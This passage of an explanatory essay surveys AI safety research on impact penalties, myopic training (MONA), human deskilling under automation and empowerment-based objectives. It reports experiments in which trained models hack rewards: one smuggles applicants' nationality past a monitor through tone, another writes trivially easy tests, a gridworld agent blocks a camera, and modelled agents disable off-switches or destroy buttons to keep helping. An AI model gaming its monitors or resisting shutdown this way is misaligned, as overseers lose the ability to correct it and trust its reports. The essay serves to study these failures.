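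Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in their simulation. The far-sighted recommender achieved more engagement than the short-sighted one (7.49 against 5.71), but its choices scored much worse when judged by the users' original preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). When they added the users' original and undisturbed preferences to the objective, the far-sighted recommender did better on the combined score (16.05 against 12.90). This is evidence in favour of long horizons, but it is limited because the recommender had been trained to maximize that same score. If the objective measured human influence poorly, a far-sighted system would use its foresight to exploit the measure's errors.

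### The case for short-sighted agents

Some safety researchers therefore want agents to look less far ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action, which the paper calls myopic optimization. An overseer provides the foresight by giving extra reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later, without waiting to see what happens. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of steps that together do something its designers would not want. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to begin such a series.

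In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to get nationality past the monitor by changing its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality labels, while the score of the model trained with MONA stayed the same.

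In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were very easy to pass. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not written.

The third experiment was a gridworld in which a camera ends the episode once the agent has pushed a box into a hole. An agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data, agents with ordinary training used this hack 91.5 per cent of the time and agents trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best of the resulting agents never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. It was trained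 for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so its low success rate may reflect the shorter training more than the imperfect overseer.

The drawback of MONA is that an agent learns only long plans whose value its overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it.

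A short-sighted agent in the permit office would have no reason to make itself indispensable, but it might become indispensable anyway, because taking over stall licences requires no long plan. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs might be. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. The agent may still change it by accident, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Human influence seems unlikely to be stable in this sense, because on the account of Kulveit and colleagues it can erode without any person or machine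 trying to erode it.

Looking only a short way ahead can also hide harm. The 2024 paper that describes Bob includes a recommender that chooses clickbait when it looks only one step ahead, because users lose trust only after they click. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with shopping advice in *RLHS*. They trained one chatbot on ratings made right after each conversation, and another on ratings made after a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it was suitable. A language model stood in for the customers during training. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. At the end of the conversation, people rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the average ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second, and the regret rates were 64 and 23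 per cent.

Misleading a customer within one conversation is a single-step hack, which MONA is not meant to prevent, so the two sets of results are compatible. They do conflict over whether the judge should see outcomes. Liang and colleagues want judges to see them, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that this could bring hacking back. In a variant of the loan experiment, they had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and based the judge's approval on the result. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by simulating outcomes with a model that the chatbot's answers do not influence. That is feasible for checking whether a television has the right resolution, but they concede that complex processes over longer periods would need something more adaptive. A town's gradual loss of control over its own offices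 is surely such a process.

### Leaving the long view to an outside body

One compromise is to keep the agents short-sighted and have an outside body review the effects of delegation every few years. No one seems to have tested this arrangement directly, but it avoids several of the problems above. The reviewers could keep a fixed baseline without giving any agent a reason to restore it. They could also measure the combined effect of ten thousand agents without working out each agent's share. They would still not know what would have happened without AI, but they could compare towns that had delegated more with those that had delegated less.

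The risk is that the review turns into another form of training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game in which an agent that defects gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. Short-sighted learners defected, as expected. The researchers then trained groups of these learners in parallel and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, although each learner was still training only on its immediate reward. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift faster and further.

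A reviewing body that renewed the licences of whichever agents served the healthiest-looking towns would select in this way, favouring agents that made towns look healthy. In the game, the effect was stronger with larger groups and more frequent selection, so a review every five years might exert little pressure by itself. The pressure would be much stronger if developers trained their next agents to do well in the review. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation. It would be safer to use the review's findings to change what people may delegate, and to keep those findings out of the agents' rewards.

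Reviewers also find losses only after they have happened. If people lost 1 per cent of their influence each quarter, they would have lost 4 per cent by the first annual review, or 18 per cent by the first five-yearly one. The reviewers could then recommend giving some of the work back to people, but this would help only if some people could still do it.

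## Can the loss of people's ability to do the work be counted as a side effect?

Two years after the handovers, the permit office issues all ten kinds of permit on time, but its staff could issue only four of them without the AI. The ordinary reachability penalty is still zero because the office can issue every kind of permit while the AI is running. A designer could instead measure fallback capacity, which is people's ability to do the work without the AI, and penalize the AI when that capacity falls.

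### A penalty on lost fallback capacity

The measure needs only a small change to relative reachability. Let W be the set of kinds of work, and let H(x; w) be 1 if the staff in situation x could do work w with the AI switched off, and 0 if they couldn't. Then

d = (1/|W|) · Σ_w max(0, H(b; w) − H(c; w))

where b is the baseline and c is the current situation. Before the first handover the staff could do all ten kinds of work and now they can do four, so six terms are 1 and d is 0.6. Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability as one member of a family of measures that add up losses in various sources of value, with a weight for each. Fallback capacity fits into the same family. The change is that it counts what people can do without the agent, where relative reachability counts what the agent can do.

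The baselines fail here for the same reasons as before. A stepwise baseline would miss a loss this gradual, and a fixed one would penalize the agent for losing a clerk who was going to retire anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, the "skilling effect". This is how well people decide once they lose the assistance, minus how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A negative value suggests they have lost skill, and a positive value suggests they have gained it. To estimate the effect, the town would need data from similar offices that never adopted the AI.

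A yes-or-no score for each kind of work is also crude. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a graded one for people who check work for errors:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, and d′ is unrelated to the penalty d. Suppose a clerk without the AI spots half of the flawed applications and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Then d′ is 0 + 1.645, and its square is 2.71. Gan and Gan use the square because the squared values for independent sources of evidence can be added together. If an untrained person would score 0.25 on this squared measure, the clerk's training and practice account for the other 2.46, which the office can track from year to year.

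### Do unused skills fade?

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect these growths in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

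The comparison was not randomized. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remained too. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could affect how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says these two results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

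After the software arrived, the centres switched it off on some days, so the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it. People who practise that often are unlikely to forget much in three months. If the drop was real, a change of habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something, seems a better explanation than lack of practice.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that disuse itself weakens skills. Gan and Gan cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. That study was also observational.

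Randomized trials have mostly tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

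Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent, and the four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24 per cent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the gaps in scores may partly reflect existing differences between the participants.

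In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants worked on twelve fraction problems with an assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the next three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had help. The researchers had excluded weak participants by a rule that was easier to pass with AI, which may have widened the gap. They corrected this in the second experiment, where the assisted group solved 71 per cent and the unassisted group 77 per cent. The assisted group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second. Participants who said they had mainly asked for hints did not decline from their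 own starting level.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. The participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

AI help can also build skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. For most users, signs of AI-like practice were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of those who had qualified for elite contests. Among recent entrants to one such contest, a larger shift towards that style of practice was associated with better results without AI. Perhaps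 the contests select people who use AI to learn more rather than to avoid learning.

The trials are good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them the answers, but weak evidence about whether established skills fade, because the sessions lasted minutes and the permit clerks have years of experience. This gap in the evidence may matter less over time, because experienced clerks retire, and an office whose new recruits never learned the work loses its ability to do it without AI, even if nobody forgets anything.

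### When a whole community learns less

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), model what happens if many people respond to AI by learning less. Good decisions in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work on a case gain specific knowledge for themselves and, as a by-product, add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI supplies advice about the specific case. The more accurate the advice, the less people gain from making an effort of their own, and the less they add to the shared stock. That stock changes as follows:

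X_{t+1} = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X_t + λE_t))

X is the stock of general knowledge, E is everyone's combined effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Suppose Σ² = 0.1 and X = 5. If effort adds 5 in each period (λE = 5), the next stock is 1/(0.1 + 1/(5 + 5)) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI leads people to halve their effort permanently, the stock falls to about 3.9 and settles there rather than collapsing.

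Collapse requires a feedback loop. In the model, specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, so as general knowledge (X) falls, people gain less from studying their own cases and cut their effort again. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at e^α/α and show that knowledge can fall to zero if α − 1 is below 1/4. Under that condition, when knowledge is near zero, a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by more than 4 per cent. There can then be a tipping point above which knowledge sustains itself and below which it collapses. More accurate AI makes collapse possible from a higher starting stock, and if the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses whatever the starting stock.

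Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy based on the model that would temporarily pause the use of AI agents to rebuild shared knowledge, then permanently cap their accuracy. Better ways to pool what people learn would also help, without making the AI less accurate.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the paper does not estimate how sharply people reduce their effort, although the collapse depends on it, and that people may put the effort they save into other problems and so generate new shared knowledge. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, which is some evidence of decline, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into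 private chats and company wikis. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations. Each cohort lives for one period, so no older people can teach younger ones.

The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. This is hard to accept when AI already helps scientists design proteins, as the paper mentions. In an extension where AI does generate general knowledge but cannot fully replace human effort, the stock of general knowledge can still fall a long way, though not to zero. The objection to this assumption matters less for fallback capacity, because knowledge that people can use only through the AI doesn't help them once the AI is off.

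A similar loss can occur inside one organisation. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that bear the full cost of their own mistakes and decide how much practice to give their human checkers. With a mediocre automated checker, people and machine together catch 86.8 per cent of errors, and the people alone catch 75.0 per cent when the machine first fails. With an excellent checker, they catch 99.3 per cent together, but the people alone catch only 21.5 per cent, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. This policy is cheaper overall, even counting the failures, so an employer can let its staff's skills decline without being short-sighted or careless.

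### Obstacles to charging the agent

The clerk loses the skill by not practising it, not because the permit agent takes it away. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It seems odd to blame the agent for this, particularly as the participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who had the assistant varied widely in how much they learned while using it.

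However, the agent can often foresee this loss and could work differently. A designer could compare the agent's behavior with another way of doing the same job, such as explaining its decisions or leaving every tenth application to a clerk. The penalty would then cover only the loss that the agent could have avoided, which seems fairer than penalizing it for the whole decline.

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, but if all skills are weighted equally, the ability to add up fees by hand counts as much as the ability to judge a planning application. Gan and Gan's partial answer is that an organisation needs little or no human reserve where it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or use a second independent check. For example, the town can safely delay a dog licence for a month, but not its response to a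 report of an unsafe building. But this test concerns emergencies, so it doesn't identify the skills people need to keep a say in how the town is run. Weighting those skills would require some view of what people care about.

Measuring the loss also takes a lot of time. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give an estimate of d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to reveal a large shortfall but not one period's decline. Testing ten kinds of permit would take 2,000 cases, or 500 hours of clerks' time at fifteen minutes a case. The AI company's own records can't replace these tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the large datasets of AI use hold millions of observations but no learning outcomes. Cheating can also distort the results. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of those who were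 supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did so in the next pilot after stricter warnings.

Even a perfect test of individual skill would not show whether the office could do the work without the AI. Suppose the office now receives a thousand stall applications a month and has two clerks who can each handle forty. H is 1 because the staff know how to do the work, but they could process only 8 per cent of the applications. The clerks would also need usable records, the legal authority to sign decisions and a manager who is free to switch the AI off.

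One kind of worker also cannot always replace another. Gan and Gan give an example from a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 per cent. Submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Similarly, an office with plenty of clerks could have too few people to settle disputed cases.

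Retraining people once the AI has failed takes time to work. If skills fade by 10 per cent a quarter and new training has no effect for four quarters, retraining does not help in the first year, so an office that needs the equivalent of ten competent clerks throughout an outage must start with 13.7.

### Drills, rotation and teaching modes

Some industries already require people to practise. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and every operator takes an annual test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A rule like the reactor operators' would take up 56 hours a quarter for each full-time clerk at the permit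 office, or about 11 per cent of their working time.

Such rules work only if somebody records how often people practise. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Practice may also not be enough, since the doctors in the colonoscopy research may have got worse even though they worked without AI on many days. Drills should therefore end with a test of what people can do.

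Rotation, in which clerks take turns working without the AI, spreads practice across the staff, but it slows permits on those days and may lead to more mistakes. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this trade-off for a firm whose AI outperforms its workers. Keeping workers involved lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails, so this reason for involving them weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. Firms also have less incentive to pay for skills that workers can take to another employer. But if workers strongly prefer jobs in which they learn, firms may invest more in skill to attract them, and that investment may go to the most skilled workers instead of the least skilled.

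In Gan and Gan's simulation, a rule that people must be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one. The organisation could also prepare for failures by accepting more false alarms. If its checkers flagged 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 per cent, with no extra training. This would harm applicants, because more sound applications would be held up.

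These are all decisions for an employer, but the agent itself can teach. It can ask the clerk for a judgment before giving its own, offer hints, or leave some cases to the clerk. A fallback penalty could make teaching the higher-scoring choice. Suppose that deciding every application itself earns the agent 1 and reduces fallback capacity by 0.1, while leaving every tenth one to a clerk earns 0.95 and reduces it by 0.02. If the penalty has a weight of 2, the first plan scores 0.80 and the second 0.91, so the agent shares the work. This is probably the best use for such a penalty, because the agent only has to choose between two ways of doing the same job.

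Teaching may take only a little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average, against 19.5 for those who had the assistant write everything. The greater difficulty may be that people don't want to be taught. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. Clerks with a queue of applicants would have even more reason to switch the teaching mode off, and a manager who bought the agent to save on their wages would have little reason to stop them.

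## Is limiting the AI's own power the same as protecting people's power?

A penalty on lost fallback capacity requires somebody to test what the clerks can do, but attainable utility preservation needs no information about people. It measures what the agent itself can achieve and penalizes the agent for changing that. The hope is that an agent that gains no power won't take any from people.

### How attainable utility preservation works

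Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider a designer who has given an agent the wrong goal and will want to correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already smashed equipment needed for the right goal. The agent doesn't know the right goal, but smashing a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. Turner and colleagues therefore penalize the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, even though it isn't meant to pursue them.

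Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect towards auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did nothing but pursue that goal. This is the attainable utility of the goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of everything the agent could have attained after waiting. Suppose three auxiliary goals have attainable utilities of 10, 8 and 2 if the agent waits, and an action would change them to 10, 5 and 4. The changes add up to 5 out of 20, so with λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.17.

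Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. They count gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to pursue any goal, while hiding would preserve all its abilities. Hiding is therefore a gain relative to doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero, but a penalty on any change would be large.

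In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave the agent 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random rewards to the states. As few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The researchers take this as evidence that very different goals depend on many of the same things. The version that learned purely by trial and error still disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown was two steps away and a one-step comparison showed only a small change. To fix this, they simulate several further steps of inaction before comparing.

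### The SafeLife experiments

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in the much larger worlds of SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The SafeLife agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green cells, which don't affect its reward.

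The researchers used a single auxiliary goal because random goals would have taken far too long to learn in a world with billions of states. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

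| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

These results were strong for 2020, since nothing in the penalty referred to green cells, but they were uneven. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on any change to the grid protected green cells better in two of the tasks, but they earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not bring the improvement the researchers had expected. When they raised λ too far, the agent stopped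 moving.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner has also made a more ambitious argument about very capable agents. It rests on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which says that if the best plan for a badly chosen goal is catastrophic for people, this is usually because the plan involves gaining power. For example, an AI built to make paperclips would seize people's factories and resist being switched off because it could then make more paperclips. If the penalty for gaining power outweighs what the agent gains from that power, it has no reason to do either, even if the designer hasn't told it what people value.

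Random auxiliary goals might not be enough for this purpose. A very capable agent could become far better at achieving its own goal while its measured ability to pursue the auxiliary ones stayed the same. Turner therefore suggested penalizing the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. But this version no longer protects vases, because breaking one doesn't affect how many paperclips the agent can make.

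Turner put the probability of the conjecture at 70 per cent and allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and so triggers a war. The mathematical support is limited, because Turner's theorems about power-seeking assume agents that act optimally and can observe the whole state of the world. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems. Turner has since rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. On this later view, rewards shape what a network learns, but the network need not end up pursuing them. If so, subtracting a penalty from the reward might not produce an agent that avoids power.

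Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because Turner considered a single capable AI and explicitly set aside what happens when many people deploy similar systems.

### Ten weak agents

Suppose the permit office buys ten agents, one for each kind of permit. The auxiliary goals are to issue as many stall licences as possible, as many dog licences as possible, and so on. The stall agent will be able to issue stall licences tomorrow whether it issues one now or waits, and it can't issue dog licences in either case. Its penalty is therefore close to zero, as are the penalties of the other nine agents. The manager gave each agent access to the files before its first step, so the baseline already includes the ability it gained from that access. The clerks end up deciding nothing, even though no agent can do more than issue one kind of permit.

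Some of the clerks' power may have passed to the manager or to the company that sells the agents. Turner has acknowledged that the penalty doesn't directly cover power gained by an agent's user. Influence can also disappear without anyone gaining it. For example, a clerk could once have refused to carry out an unfair order, but nobody in the office can do that now.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose control of their future to AI systems that seek no power and do what their users intend. They don't object to power-seeking in itself, which they think might help with some tasks, but would judge it by whether people lose agency as a result. On this view, we should measure people's loss of agency rather than the AI's power.

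Designers could keep the penalty's structure and change what it measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* already generalizes attainable utility preservation by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. In principle, one of these functions could score what people are able to do.

### A separate penalty for lost agency

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. Each option i has a score f_i, which combines how good it would be for the person and how able the person is to achieve it. The simplest measure of agency is the sum of these scores, but a large gain in one option could then hide the loss of another. So they use a weighted sum:

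K = Σ_i U_i · f_i(after the action)

U_i is 1 if the option is at least as good as before, and a weight ζ if it has become worse. The full version adds up these terms for everyone the action affects. The AI then chooses the action with the highest sum of K and the approval it expects from its user. Mitelut and colleagues insist on keeping K as a separate term because people are poor judges of their own loss of agency, and an AI that learns only from approval would learn nothing about losses that people don't notice.

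The formula's weight, ζ, works for partial losses but fails for complete ones. If someone has four options worth 1 each, and an action raises one to 3 and destroys another, the plain sum rises from 4 to 5. The weighted sum is also 5, because ζ multiplies the destroyed option's remaining value, which is zero. Subtracting twice the size of each loss would fix this by giving 5 − 2 = 3, which is below the original 4.

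Their simulations illustrate how options might disappear. In the first, a person chooses equally often among four actions with the same average reward. One always pays 1, and the others pay 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 25, 10 and 1 per cent respectively. An AI estimates the value of each action from the results and tracks which seems best. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it favoured the four actions 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, in that order. These shares differed because the estimates for the riskier actions fluctuated more.

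In the next simulation, the value the person places on each option drifts at random, and the person continues to use all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to the person. These nudges are only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps the person comes to choose just one option.

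A rough calculation makes this less surprising. If 10,000 random pushes have a typical size of 1 in either direction, they mostly cancel out and leave a net shift of about 100. If 10,000 nudges of 0.005 all favour the same option, they add up to 50. An influence that is 200 times weaker at each step therefore ends up half as strong. The nudges also go to whichever option is already ahead, which helps it stay ahead.

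The choices narrowed less when the AI knew only the person's original values. They stayed varied when the researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value, though they call this result trivial. The researchers didn't simulate the weighted penalty. The simulations involved no real people and assumed that recommendations change what people value, so they are best read as an illustration of how small, consistent influences accumulate.

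### Measuring people's power in bits

An older measure, empowerment, comes from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of the world, which is the most information the choice of action can carry about what happens next. An agent with eight buttons, each with a different, reliable result, has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Amodei and colleagues considered keeping an AI's own empowerment low to prevent side effects, but Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. Other researchers have instead tried to build AI that increases its user's empowerment.

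Helping one user can harm other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in randomly generated gridworlds. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of these gridworlds, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities. An AI meant to protect people's power in general therefore needs a way to weigh one person's power against another's.

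Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose such a method in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and develop it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They make human power the AI's goal and build up their measure of it in four stages.

The first stage calculates C, a person's capability to attain a single goal. A goal is any condition that the person might want the world to meet. C is 1 if the world already meets the goal. Otherwise, C is the probability that the person will bring it about, given how the AI and other people behave, discounted for delay as in relative reachability.

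The second stage combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power:

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

Here ζ is unrelated to the weight in Mitelut and colleagues' formula, and the 2026 paper suggests setting it to 2. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, so eight such goals give 3 bits. Squaring C favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, which lets the person reach any of four outcomes with probability ½, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If there are k outcomes and each happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, I is −log₂ k.

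The third stage combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

A higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 3 bits each, the sum is ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼ and P is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 6 bits, but the sum is 1/32 + ½ and P is only about 0.91. The 2026 paper also proves that if someone falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k others who have 1 bit each can make up for it, however large the gain, provided that k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person when ξ = 1 and 15 when ξ = 4. For it to reach 10,000, ξ would have to be about 13.3.

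This formula does cover a handover that someone requested. Suppose a manager, a clerk and an applicant each have 3 bits, and handing the clerk's work to an AI gives the manager and the applicant 4 bits each and leaves the clerk with 2. With ξ = 1, the sum is 3/8 both before and after, so P doesn't change. If a second applicant also gained one bit, P would rise and the handover would count as an improvement. With ξ = 2 and one applicant, P falls from 4.42 to 3.83. Whether an AI should accept the work therefore depends on the value of ξ, which somebody has to choose on moral grounds.

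Oddly, the formula lowers P whenever a child is born, however much power that child will have, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum. The 2026 paper acknowledges that applying the method on a large scale is likely to raise problems of population ethics.

The last stage looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ_u γ^u · 2^(−η·P_u))^ρ]

P_u is the value of P after u steps, γ discounts the future, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η penalizes uneven power over time, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. Suppose η and ρ are both 1, and there are two periods with no discounting. If P is 2 in both periods, L is 1. If P is 4 in the first and 0 in the second, L is about −0.09. An AI with this objective would therefore give up some of people's power now to avoid a collapse later.

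The AI chooses actions with a higher L more often, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham want this softer form of maximization because the measure is bound to leave out some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully might sacrifice them. The 2026 paper also mentions using the measure as a constraint. The AI would help its user in any way not expected to leave people with less power in the long run than if power stayed at its present level. This version is closest to an impact penalty, and it would be easier to combine with the work people buy AI to do.

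### What an AI with this objective would do

The 2026 paper proves several results about small, idealized situations. An AI that decides how many options to offer people would not offer as many as possible, because people make more mistakes when the menu is long. For a person with a rationality parameter of 2, where 0 means choosing at random, the best number is about six. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once before carrying out an irreversible command. It also makes binding promises about its behaviour where it can, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

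The result about off-switches is more troubling. In the model, a person has a pause button and a button that destroys the AI for good. In most cases the AI disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help. It leaves the pause button working as long as pauses are rare or cost the person little. When the person has plenty of power either way, the condition is roughly

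p · γ · d < 1

where p is the probability that the person pauses the AI at each step and d is the number of bits the person loses while it is paused. If d is 1, the condition always holds. If d is 10, it holds only when p is below about 10 per cent, and if d is 50, only when p is below about 2 per cent. The more people depend on the AI, the stronger its reason to stop them from switching it off. In a society that had already delegated most of its work, an AI with this objective could make the delegation permanent in order to protect human power.

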